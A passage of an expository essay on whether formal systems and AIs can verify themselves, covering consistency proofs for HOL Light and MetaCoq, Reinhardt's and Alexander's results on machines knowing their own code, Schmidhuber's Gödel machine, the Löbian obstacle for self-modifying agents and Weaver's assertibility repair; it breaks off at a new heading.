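- HOL Light with one extra axiom about sets proves that its full logic is consistent.

Under the axiom of infinity, there is a function from individuals (the basic objects) to individuals that gives different outputs for different inputs and never outputs at least one individual. Adding 1 is such a function on the whole numbers, because it never gives 0. No finite collection has such a function.

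Without this axiom, the logic can describe a world with one individual and two truth values. This world has two functions from individuals to truth values, four functions from truth values to truth values, and finitely many functions of every other kind. Harrison proved that every statement the rules derive is true in such a world. Since some statements are false there, the rules can't derive every statement, so they are consistent.

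The full logic needs a much larger world, with an infinite set, the set of all its subsets, the set of all subsets of that, and so on. Each set is larger than the one before, and HOL Light can't prove that any single set is large enough to hold them all. Harrison's extra axiom is the assumption that such a set exists. Ordinary set theory can prove this, so the assumption is not exotic.

The result without infinity is still useful because, as Harrison writes, almost all the bugs in the code of HOL systems involved renaming variables, and those bugs lead to contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. But his model of the kernel left out the rules for introducing new definitions and some features of the programming language. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* later extended the proofs to type definitions and described a verified kernel written in the language CakeML.

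The proof is circular in that a bug in HOL Light could have allowed it to "prove" that it has no bugs. Harrison replied that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere was unlikely to appear in this particular proof. Isabelle, whose code is organised quite differently, could also check a log of the proof. In *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), Hales reports that Mark Adams later imported the proof into a third system, HOL Zero. Hales expected proof assistants to eventually verify one another so thoroughly that an error in one would mean all the major ones had failed together.

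### Where a logic can certify a copy of itself

In *HOL in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) located the boundary between Harrison's two results more precisely. They represented a version of higher-order logic as data inside Isabelle/HOL, whose own logic includes an axiom of infinity. Isabelle/HOL can prove the represented logic consistent as long as that logic has no axiom of infinity. As in Harrison's proof, a world with one individual is enough to show this.

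The copy can even include an endless list of statements that there is at least 1 individual, at least 2, at least 3 and so on. No finite world makes them all true, but every proof has finitely many steps, so it uses only finitely many of them. If the largest number in the statements a proof uses is 1,000, a world with 1,000 individuals makes those statements true, so the proof can't end in a contradiction. This argument proves the whole list consistent without constructing an infinite world.

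The argument fails for the axiom of infinity because that axiom is a single statement that is false in every finite world. Benzmüller and Kirchner also show that the axiom implies every statement on the list, but that the list doesn't imply the axiom.

Benzmüller and Kirchner argue that Isabelle/HOL can't prove the copy consistent by any other method if the copy has both the axiom of infinity and an axiom of choice. An axiom of choice provides functions that select one suitable object for each input. With both axioms, the copy can express the core of Isabelle/HOL's own logic, so Gödel's theorem applies. A computer has checked the paper's numbered theorems, but not this last step. Benzmüller and Kirchner make no such claim for a copy that has infinity without choice.

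The proof that the stronger copy is consistent adds a universe of sets to Isabelle/HOL and makes only seven assumptions about it. In the model built for the proof, every type of object lies within finitely many steps of the whole numbers, where each step forms the set of all subsets of the previous set. The model uses only a small part of what ordinary set theory provides.

An AI could similarly use its full theory to certify a weaker part of it. Reasoning about the eight-bit machine needs no infinite collections, for example, so the AI could prove that the rules it uses for such machines never lead to a contradiction. This proof would still depend on the full theory, which would remain uncertified.

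### The property that MetaCoq assumes

The proof assistant Coq has a more complicated logic and a more complicated kernel, with about 20,000 lines of OCaml and 10,000 of C. Sozeau (2021), in *Touring the MetaCoq Project*, writes that nobody had found an inconsistency in Coq's implemented rules in 30 years, but that at least once a year someone reported bugs in the code that had let Coq accept a proof of a contradiction.

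The MetaCoq project uses Coq to write a new checker for Coq's logic and to prove that the checker accepts exactly what the logic's rules allow. The proofs cover a large part of the logic, but they leave out Coq's module system and assume that the check on recursive definitions is correct.

The project assumes one axiom, strong normalization. In Coq, a proof is a kind of program, and strong normalization means that every valid program of this kind finishes, whatever order its steps run in. The checker sometimes has to run these programs to decide whether two statements are equivalent, so without the axiom the project couldn't show that the checker always finishes.

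Coq can't prove the axiom that its whole logic is normalizing, meaning that every proof can be run until it reaches a simplest form. Dowek and Miquel (2023) explain in *Relative normalization* that normalization implies consistency, so Gödel's theorem applies to it too. Roughly, if every proof can be run to a simplest form, then a proof of a contradiction could be as well. But the rules allow no proof of a contradiction in simplest form, so no contradiction can be proved.

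Even so, while proving that the checker accepts everything the rules allow, the team discovered that Coq's rule for reasoning by cases was itself faulty. Coq's developers then changed how the system represents such reasoning.

### Whether the code follows its rules

Gödel's theorem concerns the rules of a theory, and people often apply it too widely. Paulson rejects the view, which many hold, that incompleteness means nobody can formalise mathematics, since mathematicians have evidently done so. He adds in *Do Gödel's incompleteness theorems matter?* (2021) that the need for stronger axioms is no obstacle either, because users can add them to a proof assistant.

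The same objection applies to the idea that a proof checker can't verify its own code. Verifying the code means proving that the checker accepts a text only if it is a proof under the stated rules. This can be true even if the rules are inconsistent. For example, someone could add the axiom 0 = 1 to Peano arithmetic, write a correct checker for the resulting system, and prove in ordinary Peano arithmetic that the checker is correct. That proof wouldn't imply that the rules are consistent, so Gödel's theorem doesn't rule it out.

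MetaCoq is a partial exception, since its checker may have to run long computations before applying a rule. Proving that the checker always finishes requires an assumption strong enough to imply consistency. A checker that stopped after a fixed number of steps would always finish, but it would reject some valid proofs.

An AI that acts only on statements its checker accepts can prove that every statement it acts on has a proof in the formal system T, as long as the hardware works, but it can't prove in T that it never acts on a false statement. In practice, the guarantee it can prove covers the more common failures. The contradictions found each year in the proof assistant Coq came from errors in its code, while its rules were much more reliable.

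Hardware can fail even if the code is perfect. Hales estimated that at typical error rates, stray particles would cause about 40 memory errors in one 77-hour calculation that used 64 gigabytes of memory. About five runs of that calculation gave identical results, which is good evidence that no such error affected the answer.

### Theories that prove their own consistency

From 1993 onwards, the computer scientist Dan Willard constructed theories that prove their own consistency. They don't violate Gödel's theorem, because they contain too little arithmetic to meet its conditions.

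Willard's theories take subtraction and division as basic operations, since these never produce a number larger than the one they start from. The theories can still prove that 12 × 12 = 144, but they can't prove that every two numbers have a product. This limits how quickly they can prove that large numbers exist. Starting from 2, ten doublings give 2,048, while ten squarings give a number with 309 digits. Gödel's argument encodes proofs as numbers, and it requires numbers that grow quickly enough to encode proofs about other proofs.

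Giving up multiplication in this sense would seriously limit an AI's ability to understand code. Suppose a program has a loop that runs n times, and each pass contains another loop of n steps. The program takes at least n × n steps, so proving that it finishes for every n requires proving that n × n always exists, which Willard's theories can't do.

The guarantee is also limited. The versions that can prove that any two numbers have a sum certify only proofs without lemmas, which are intermediate results proved once and then reused. Any proof with lemmas can be rewritten without them, but it may become enormously longer, and these theories are too weak to prove that the rewriting is always possible. To certify ordinary proofs, Willard had to weaken the theories further, so that they can't prove that every number has a next one.

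Willard's theories prove their own consistency by having it as an axiom. The axiom states, roughly, that no contradiction follows from the other axioms together with this one. Anyone can write such an axiom for Peano arithmetic, but by Gödel's theorem the resulting theory is inconsistent. Willard's theories are weaker, and he proved from outside them that adding the axiom does not make them inconsistent. A reasoner working inside one of these theories could cite the theory's consistency but would have no independent evidence for it.

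### Consistency as a list of statements

In 2019 the logician Sergei Artemov argued that Con(T), a single statement about all proofs, is not the only way to express consistency. He replaces it with a scheme, an infinite list of statements with one for every possible text: text 1 is not a proof of 0 = 1, text 2 is not a proof of 0 = 1, and so on. Mathematicians already accept other schemes, such as the principle of induction in Peano arithmetic.

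Artemov describes a method that takes any text and constructs a proof in Peano arithmetic that the text isn't a proof of 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic can also prove that the method always works. The method relies on the fact that Peano arithmetic can define truth for statements up to any fixed level of complexity, although not for all statements at once. If the text is a proof, it has a most complex line, so Peano arithmetic can define truth for all of its lines and show that each is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, it can't be the last line. Artemov sees this as a way to carry out part of the mathematician David Hilbert's programme, which aimed for mathematics to prove its own consistency by elementary means.

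The result is correct but gives a reasoner little assurance. For any particular text, a reasoner can get the same answer by checking whether the last line is 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic can also prove by a much simpler argument that every statement on the list has a proof. If a given text isn't a proof of 0 = 1, a direct check shows this. If it is one, Peano arithmetic proves everything, including the statement that the text isn't a proof of 0 = 1. This argument also works in an inconsistent theory, so the fact that every statement on the list has a proof is not by itself evidence of consistency.

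Artemov's method is more informative because it shows why each proof avoids the contradiction. But Peano arithmetic still can't derive "every statement on the list is true" from "every statement on the list has a proof". That step requires the general principle that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true, which Löb's theorem prevents it from proving. A reasoner that wants one guarantee for all its future proofs needs Con(T) itself.

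## Knowing which program one is

A program can have its complete source code and prove many things about it without knowing that the code is its own. Lenat's Cyc was in a similar position. An AI can apply a proof about some code to itself only if it knows that it runs on that code. Whether it can be certain of this depends on what else it knows about itself, in particular whether it knows that it never makes mistakes.

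### Lucas's argument and Benacerraf's reply

The question arose from a dispute about whether human minds are machines. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas, 1961), the British philosopher John Lucas argued that no machine can do everything a human mind can. A machine that proves theorems corresponds to a formal theory. If the theory is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, Gödel's method produces a sentence that the machine can't prove. In Lucas's view, a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true, so the person isn't that machine.

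Lucas compared the dispute to a game. His opponent proposes a machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas finds a true sentence that the machine can't prove. If the opponent adds that sentence as an axiom, the result is a new machine with a new unprovable sentence. The same happens if the opponent adds a rule that generates such sentences.

The argument has a gap, because Gödel's reasoning shows only that the sentence is true if the machine is consistent. To win every round, Lucas would have to know whether each proposed machine is consistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows how hard this can be with the example of a machine that reasons in Peano arithmetic with one extra axiom, the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. This theory is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, so Lucas would have to settle the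 hypothesis to judge that one machine.

Lucas answered that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency, because people withdraw a statement when they notice that it contradicts another. But he can use this against a machine proposed as a model of his mind only if he also knows that the model is accurate.

Gödel had drawn a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. According to Koellner, he allowed that, in pure mathematics, the human mind might be equivalent to a machine "unable to completely understand its own functioning".

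Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a paper first published in 1967, worked out this possibility in detail. He assumed that whatever a reasoner can prove is true, and asked whether there could be a program W that meets three conditions:

- The reasoner can prove that W lists the basic truths of arithmetic.
- The reasoner can prove that W lists only statements that the reasoner can prove.
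- W lists everything that the reasoner can prove.

If all three hold, the reasoner can prove that W is consistent, because every statement W lists is provable and therefore true. W must then list the statement that W is consistent. Gödel's second theorem then implies that W is inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption that everything W lists is true.

Lucas would reject the third condition and conclude that the reasoner is not a machine. Benacerraf pointed out that one of the other two may be false instead. He wrote that a reasoner may be a machine, but "perhaps I cannot ascertain which one".

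The argument applies only if the reasoner has W's program text, or a name from which it can work out the text. Someone who knows W only as "the program in that sealed box" can't write down W's Gödel sentence. The limit also applies when a machine examines the program of an identical machine. It can't prove the first two conditions about that machine either, even if it never realises that the two are alike.

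Benacerraf added an appendix showing that his own assumptions might be inconsistent. If a reasoner can number its sentences and apply the phrase "I can prove" to those numbers, it can construct a sentence that is true exactly when the reasoner can't prove it. If the reasoner also accepts that whatever it proves is true, it can prove this sentence and so reach a contradiction, without any assumption about machines. To study the question about machines separately, logicians needed a way of describing knowledge that excludes this paradox.

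### A logic of knowledge

In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt worked with such a system, called epistemic arithmetic. It adds a symbol K to Peano arithmetic. K(φ) means that the machine knows φ, where φ can be any statement of the system, including one that contains K. The symbol obeys four axioms:

1. The machine knows all of logic: K(φ) holds whenever φ is a logical truth.
2. Its knowledge is closed under inference: if K(φ → ψ) and K(φ), then K(ψ).
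3. It is factive, so everything it knows is true: K(φ) → φ.
4. It knows what it knows: K(φ) → K(K(φ)).

The machine also knows Peano arithmetic and, in Reinhardt's system, all four of these axioms.

*A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2018) gives simple examples that show the difference between being factive and knowing that one is factive. A program that lists no statements is factive, because it never lists a false one. A program that lists every statement isn't factive, because it lists 0 ≠ 0. A program that lists exactly the consequences of Peano arithmetic is factive, but it doesn't know that it is.

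Logicians call K an operator because it attaches to a statement, not to the statement's number. A machine therefore can't use K alone to construct the sentence "I don't know this sentence", which avoids the paradox in Benacerraf's appendix. But the risk of paradox returns if the machine knows that it knows exactly the sentences program e lists. "Program e lists sentence number n" is a statement of arithmetic, so the machine can use it to express "I know sentence number n".

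### How the contradiction arises

Reinhardt proved that a machine of this kind can't know which program it is. The proof below follows Alexander's shorter version. Suppose that a factive machine knows two further things for every statement φ:

- **Its code.** It knows that K(φ) holds exactly when program e lists φ.
- **Its factivity.** It knows that K(φ) → φ.

Let G be a sentence such that Peano arithmetic proves that G is true exactly when program e does not list G. Such a sentence exists for the same reason that a program can obtain its own text.

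1. The machine knows that G is true exactly when e doesn't list G, because it knows arithmetic.
2. It knows that e lists G exactly when it knows G, because it knows its code. So it knows that G is false exactly when it knows G.
3. It knows that if it knows G, then G is true, because it knows its factivity.
4. It can now infer G. If G were false, the machine would know G, and G would be true. Its knowledge includes logic and is closed under inference, so it knows G.
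5. Since the machine is factive, what it knows about its code is true. It knows G, so e lists G.
6. Since the machine is factive, G is true. So e doesn't list G, which contradicts step 5.

The proof uses the machine's knowledge of its own factivity only in step 3. Steps 5 and 6 require the machine to be factive, but not to know that it is. The proof does not use the axiom that the machine knows what it knows.

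Earlier proofs took as a background assumption that the machine knows its own factivity, meaning it knows that whatever it knows is true. They therefore seemed to show that no such machine could know its own code. The contradiction they derived shows only that it can't know both its code and its factivity.

### A machine that knows it is truthful

One way to avoid the contradiction is to drop the knowledge that step 2 uses. Reinhardt conjectured that a machine could still know that it is factive and that it is some program, without knowing which one. The logician Timothy Carlson proved this conjecture in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2000).

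In symbols, the two kinds of knowledge differ only in the order of K and ∃e, which means "there is a program e such that":

- ∃e K(program e lists what I know): there is a particular program that the machine knows to be its own.
- K(∃e program e lists what I know): the machine knows that some program is its own.

A ticket holder may likewise know that one of a hundred tickets will win without knowing which one. Koellner suspects that confusing the two orders led some people to believe they had proved that minds aren't machines.

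Carlson's proof relies on deep results about infinite ordinals, but a machine that knows only its own factivity is easier to describe. The machine in Alexander's example knows exactly what follows from a short list of axioms, which include K(φ) → φ. A programmer can write a program e that lists those consequences.

The machine can have access to the text of program e. Because it knows arithmetic, it can follow any run of e and prove, for each statement e lists, that e lists it. But it can't know that e lists exactly the statements the machine itself knows. Lenat saw the same limitation in Cyc.

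A programmer also can't fix this by adding the axiom "I am program e". The new machine knows something that e never lists, so its program is no longer e, and the axiom is false.

### A machine that knows its exact code

The other way out is to drop step 3. Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructed a factive machine that knows precisely which program it is but doesn't know that it is factive. The construction uses the recursion theorem to find a program for which the axiom "I am program e" remains true after it has been added:

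1. For each number e, write down a set of axioms. They include Peano arithmetic, the axioms of knowledge other than factivity, and the statement that K(φ) holds exactly when program e lists φ. The machine also knows each of these axioms.
2. Write a program that lists everything that follows from the axioms. This program depends on e, because the axioms mention e. Call it f(e).
3. For most values of e, the programs e and f(e) list different statements. If program 12 lists only statements about prime numbers, for example, a machine that follows the axioms for e = 12 is wrong about its own code.
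4. By the recursion theorem, there is a number e for which e and f(e) list exactly the same statements. Choose that e, and let the machine know exactly those statements.

The axiom about the machine's code is now true, because program e lists exactly what the machine knows. Alexander checked that the other axioms are also true. Since only truths follow from true axioms, the machine is factive.

Alexander reached this conclusion by reasoning from outside the machine. The machine itself can't reach it, because it would then know both its code and its factivity. By Löb's theorem, this machine knows an instance of factivity, K(φ) → φ, only when it already knows φ.

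The machine also never learns its own sentence G. If it knew G, e would list G and G would be false, but the machine knows nothing false. So e doesn't list G, and G is true. The remainder therefore includes a true sentence about a program that the machine knows to be its own. Anyone else who knows the program and knows that the machine is factive can work out that G is true.

Gödel described the same choice in conversations that the logician Hao Wang recorded. He said that if a computer were equivalent to human mathematical intuition, people would either not know its exact specification or not know that it works correctly.

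### Machines that know each other

A machine that can't know its own factivity may still know another machine's. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) studies infinite families of machines ranked in a well-founded order, meaning that no sequence of machines can go down the ranking forever. The results are easiest to see with three machines, ranked from machine 1 at the bottom to machine 3 at the top.

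In one arrangement of three machines, each knows the exact programs of all three, including its own. Machine 3 knows that machines 1 and 2 are factive, machine 2 knows that machine 1 is, and machine 1 doesn't know this about any of them. The proof first shows that machine 1's axioms are true, so machine 2 is right that machine 1 is factive. It then shows the same for machine 2's axioms, so machine 3 is right about both.

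In the other arrangement, each machine knows that anything it or a machine below it knows is true. It knows the exact programs of the machines below it, but it knows only that it and the machines above it each have some program.

If two machines know a basic rule about ordinals, they can't both know each other's program and factivity. Ordinals continue past the counting numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on to ω, then ω + 1 and beyond. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) represents some ordinals by programs that print other programs. A program that prints nothing stands for 0. If everything a program prints stands for an ordinal, the program stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all of those. For example, a program that prints the program for 0 stands for 1, and one that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on without end stands for ω.

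Suppose machine A knows machine B's program and knows that B is factive. A can then write a program Q that prints every program that B knows to stand for an ordinal. A knows that B is right about all of them, so A knows that Q also stands for an ordinal. That ordinal is greater than any for which B knows a program. If B also knew A's program and knew that A is factive, then by the same argument B would know a program for an ordinal greater than any for which A knows one. These two results contradict each other, so B cannot know both things about A.

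No sequence of ordinals can go down forever, so machines cannot form an endless chain in which each knows the next one's program and factivity. A machine therefore cannot know both things about itself, because repeating that machine would give such a chain. This second proof of Reinhardt's result needs no self-referential sentence like G.

Alexander proved that without the rule about ordinals, both arrangements are possible for some rankings that go down forever, although the proof doesn't construct an example.

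Alexander measures a machine's intelligence by the size of the ordinals it knows, and uses the result to question Good's intelligence explosion. A designer would presumably know its successor's program and know that the successor's mathematics is right, so it would rank above the successor. This is weak evidence against an explosion. A successor that proved the same theorems a thousand times faster, or was much better at engineering, would get the same score. A designer may also build a successor without being certain that everything it will ever prove is true. Alexander notes that two designers could avoid the result by each writing part of the program and keeping it secret from the other.

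### The idealisations

These machines have unlimited time and know every logical truth. Koellner observes that most logical truths have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. A real AI has asserted only finitely many statements, and what it asserts depends partly on what it has observed.

To connect the theory with such a system, Alexander imagines ordering an AI to list forever every fact it knows in a certain formal language, and then cutting off all its inputs. The results apply to the list a well-behaved AI would produce from then on. Some other AIs would stop early, and others would list φ and φ → ψ but never ψ. The list might also differ if the AI had received different information before the cutoff.

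Real systems don't draw every possible inference, but this does little to prevent the contradiction. The machine needs only the short inference in step 4, which an AI that can prove theorems about software can make. To avoid the contradiction, it would have to refuse this one inference while accepting others of the same form. Lucas objected to a similar proposal on the grounds that a machine is irrational if it applies a rule on some occasions and not on others without a good reason.

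Requiring certainty is a more serious idealisation. If a machine is only 99 per cent confident that what it knows is true, it can no longer treat the premise from step 3 as certain. The logical inductor described earlier, which works with probabilities, comes close to having both kinds of knowledge, although it cannot extend its trust in itself to self-contradicting sentences like G.

### A fallible AI with a copy of its code

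An AI that makes mistakes isn't factive, so it loses nothing by not believing that it is factive. It can still use good evidence to know, in the ordinary sense, which program it is, for example by comparing its running code with a copy that its developers published.

The philosopher David Chalmers considered this kind of evidence in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995), a review of a book in which the physicist Roger Penrose revived Lucas's argument. Chalmers wrote that a formal system can't tell by introspection which system it is, but that it could learn this from outside without contradiction, because it would then be using information it didn't contain.

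Penrose had another argument that seems to exclude even this. Suppose a reasoner who is certain of its own soundness learns that it is the formal system F. It now reasons with a larger system, F′, which is F plus the fact "I am F". It concludes that F is sound, because it is sound itself, and that F′ is sound too, because the added fact is true. It can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, though F′ can't prove it.

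Chalmers replied that the problem comes from the reasoner's certainty about itself, not from its knowledge that it is F. By an argument adapted from Löb, any reasoner contradicts itself if it can number its own statements, knows how it draws inferences, and asserts with certainty that it is consistent. This holds even if the reasoner doesn't know which program it is, or isn't a program at all.

This matters for an AI because text is data to it, and it can easily refer to its own statements by number. Carlson's machine can know its factivity only because K doesn't apply to numbers. Koellner notes that a suitable theory of truth can lift this restriction, and *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner 2018) describes such a system. But an AI that reasons about its own statements in the usual way must give up certainty about its own soundness whether or not it knows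 its code, so learning its code doesn't require it to give up anything more.

The ability to correct mistakes doesn't restore that certainty. Lucas argued that a fallible machine that corrects itself is still subject to Gödel's results, and a version of Reinhardt's argument supports him. A procedure settles on a statement if it asserts the statement and never withdraws it. Let G instead be a sentence that is true exactly when procedure e never settles on G. The six steps are otherwise the same, and they show that if a machine counts as knowing only the statements it settles on, it can't know both that e is its procedure and that everything it settles on is true.

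The AI can know its exact program and still have well-founded confidence in its answers. If 9,990 of its last 10,000 answers to a certain kind of question were right, it can be about 99.9 per cent confident that the next one will be right. It shouldn't apply that record to G, because asserting G would make G false. An AI that knows its own program can work this out in advance and leave G off its list.

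## Rewriting one's own code with a guarantee

An AI that has its own source code can edit it. But an edit may make the program worse, and the edited version will then make all later edits. One cautious policy is to make an edit only after proving that it is worth making. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) turned this policy into a full design in *Gödel Machines*.

### The Gödel machine

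The machine runs in discrete time steps. Its memory holds a clock, inputs, outputs and a program p. One part of p, the problem solver, interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other part, the proof searcher, searches for proofs that justify rewriting p. The machine is designed to maximise its utility, such as the total reward expected over the rest of its lifetime.

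The program includes axioms of several kinds:

- **Hardware axioms** state how each instruction changes the memory. One of them might say that the pointer marking the machine's place in the program goes up by 1 at each step unless there is a jump.
- **Initial-state axioms** state what the memory contains at the start, including the text of p. The axioms are part of p, but this causes no regress, because a program can reconstruct its own text.
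- **Environment axioms** state what the machine may assume about how the world responds to its outputs. They can be as loose as a set of possible probability distributions.
- **Reward and utility axioms** give the value of each input and the cost of each computation, and define the total to maximise.

The machine also has the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability. A rewrite then happens as follows:

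1. The searcher runs many short programs called proof techniques, each for a limited time. A technique can read any part of the memory, including p.
2. The technique builds a proof line by line. It can only add an axiom, apply a rule of inference, or record what it observes in the machine's memory, so it can't add an invalid line.
3. The technique also writes a second program, called switchprog, which would carry out a particular rewrite.
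4. The searcher checks whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem. This is a statement that at a certain time t, the expected utility of running switchprog is higher than the expected utility of leaving p as it is.
5. If so, and if t hasn't passed yet, the machine waits until t and then hands control to switchprog. Switchprog can rewrite all of p, including the proof searcher and the axioms, but it can't change the clock or the inputs.

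When the machine records an observation in step 2, part of the memory may change while it is being read. The machine therefore first checks whether reading a value would disturb it, and records nothing if it would. Schmidhuber notes that the machine can sometimes deduce such a value from its code instead.

Shorter proof techniques get more time. With 16 possible instructions, for example, each extra instruction divides a technique's share of the time by 16. Schmidhuber proves that the search takes at most a constant multiple of the time the fastest suitable technique would need alone. But for a technique of 20 instructions, that constant is about 16^20, roughly a trillion trillion.

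### What global optimality means

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making it now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another one. This follows from the wording of the target theorem. If the machine leaves p as it is, p keeps searching, so the value of not switching includes every rewrite it might find later. If a rewrite available now is worth 100, but within the hour the machine would find one worth 120 after subtracting the utility lost by searching and waiting, then switching now isn't better than waiting, and the target theorem for the first rewrite is false.

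The comparison also covers a rewrite's effects on later rewrites, so the machine doesn't need a separate program to supervise the searcher, or another to supervise that one.

The result's two stated conditions are that a formal language can express the utility function and that the axioms are consistent. But consistent axioms can still be false. If they described the computer as having twice as much memory as it has, for example, the machine could prove that a disastrous rewrite was useful. The axioms therefore also have to be true, and the machine can't prove that they are.

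Calling the new program "globally optimal" means only that the machine could expect nothing better from its own search, so a better program may still exist.

### Useful rewrites that it never makes

Schmidhuber grants that even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore any improvement whose value can't be proved from its axioms. A real machine must also ignore improvements whose value it can't prove in time.

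Some improvements have short proofs. Suppose the initial problem solver begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing, while pressing a lever would earn a reward at every step. It may then be easy to prove that the machine should stop the set-up and press the lever. The machine only has to show which option has the higher utility, without calculating either utility.

Suppose the machine trains a neural network to replace its problem solver, and the network earns twice as much reward as the current solver in a thousand trials. An engineer would probably install it, but the Gödel machine first needs a proof that the network will earn more on average over the rest of the machine's life. Although its environment axioms might imply that past trials are a good guide to future ones, the machine would still have to derive the result from those axioms and the text of the network, and that proof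 may be far too long to find.

Schmidhuber considers the objection that, by Rice's theorem, the machine could prove only trivial improvements useful. He replies that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, whereas the machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. This is a good reply, but there is another difficulty. He suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. A faster searcher finds later rewrites sooner, which helps only if those rewrites are good. To show that the later rewrites will be good, the machine has to show that the target theorems it proves in future will be true.

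### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this difficulty in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post announcing their paper, describes "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of highly similar agents and so create a repeating pattern.

Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant and takes an action only after proving in a formal theory T that the action is safe. It plans to hand control to a faster successor that follows the same rule and also reasons in T. Building the successor is an action, so the AI must first prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. Let S(b) be the statement that action b is safe, and □S(b) the statement that T proves S(b).

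1. The parent has read the successor's code. It can therefore prove that if the successor takes action b, then □S(b).
2. The parent needs to prove that if the successor takes action b, then S(b).
3. It could get from the first statement to the second if it could prove □S(b) → S(b).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □S(b) → S(b) only if T already proves S(b).

The parent therefore can't approve the successor just because the successor demands a proof. For each possible action, it has to prove either that the action is safe or that the successor won't take it. This is feasible if the successor will only choose between three valves. But the usual reason for building a more capable successor is that it will find actions the parent hasn't thought of.

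The mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) describes related cases in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*. In one, an agent builds an assistant that only proves theorems. The assistant reports that it has proved A, and the agent knows that the assistant reasons in T, but the agent can't conclude A until it has checked the proof line by line. In another, the agent can prove that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A is too long to write out.

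A designer could deal with both cases by letting the agent act on "A has a proof in T" wherever it may act on A. But Weaver points out that this rule isn't enough for an agent that has proved "either A is true, or A has a proof in T". Either possibility would justify the action, but the agent doesn't know which holds, so the rule doesn't apply.

### Giving each successor a weaker theory

One way around the obstacle is for each successor to use a weaker theory than its parent. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ with the same principle about T₁, and so on. By Löb's theorem, none of these theories can prove such a principle about itself, but each later one can prove it about the theory before it. A parent that reasons in T₃ can therefore approve a successor that reasons in T₂, which can approve one that reasons in T₁,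 and so on down to T₀.

Each generation can prove a little less than the one before it. For example, T₃ can settle whether T₂'s version of the program P described earlier ever halts, but T₂ can't. The loss might hardly affect an AI that mostly proves ordinary facts about software.

The limit on the number of generations is more serious. An AI that starts with T₁₀₀ and rewrites itself once a day reaches T₀ after 100 days. After that, it can approve only successors that reason in something weaker than Peano arithmetic. A stronger starting point only postpones this. An AI whose theory proves every theory on the list trustworthy can approve a successor that uses the millionth one, but later successors must work down the list from there. As with the ranked machines described earlier, the descent must end because no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever.

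Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to build an endless line of agents in which each can justify activating the next and no agent's theory falls below a set strength. Weaver calls these constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor", which he thinks is probably unavoidable.

### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver's own repair adds the predicate "assertible" to the theory. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect justification for asserting it. The theory lets one infer "A is assertible" from A, but it has no axiom for the reverse step. It also doesn't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

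Under these restrictions, the theory proves that its own consistency and all of its theorems are assertible. This doesn't contradict Gödel's second theorem, because the theory still can't prove that it is consistent.

Weaver then gives the agent a rule that if it may act on A, it may also act on "A is assertible". When the assistant reports a proof of A, the agent can conclude that A is assertible and act without checking the proof. The same rule works for "either A is true, or A has a proof", because A is assertible in both cases.

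The agent cannot infer that A is true from the fact that A is assertible, but it acts on A anyway because its designer has told it that it may. The designer can have good grounds for this, because Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the extended theory never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. If the original theory is merely consistent, the extended theory may prove that 0 = 1 is assertible.

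This repair works for an assistant that only proves theorems. A successor that acts for itself is harder, because the parent must approve all of its future judgements at once. Weaver's solution weakens what each agent must prove before it acts. Agent 1 proves the statement "the goal will be achieved" with "it is assertible that" placed in front of it κ₁ times, rather than the statement alone. Agent 2 uses κ₂ repetitions, which is one fewer, and each later agent uses one fewer than the agent before it.

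If κ₁ were 5, then κ₆ would be 0 and agent 7 would have no number to use. Weaver therefore never gives κ₁ a value. Any finite part of the list of conditions can be met by a large enough number, so the list is consistent, but no ordinary whole number meets them all. He suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. The line of agents then never ends, but it is hard to say what an agent has established by proving such a statement.

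### Logics that block Löb's theorem

The proof of Löb's theorem uses the principle that if a theory T proves A, then T proves that it proves A. Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics that drop the corresponding principle for belief and knowledge, so an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it. The usual proof of Löb's theorem then fails, and the agent can believe that its beliefs never contradict each other.

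The repair would severely limit an AI. If its beliefs are theorems stored in a file, it can easily check whether a certain theorem is there, as any program could. To benefit from the repair, it would have to be unable to draw general conclusions from that check.

The repair also doesn't work for Ahrenbach's account of knowledge, which keeps the principle that whatever the agent knows is true. Ahrenbach wants his logics to handle self-referential sentences, so the paradox from Benacerraf's appendix arises again. The agent can prove, and so know, a sentence that is true exactly when the agent doesn't know it. This contradiction doesn't depend on the agent knowing what it knows, so the logics would have to exclude that sentence when they deal with knowledge.

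### Proofs of limited length

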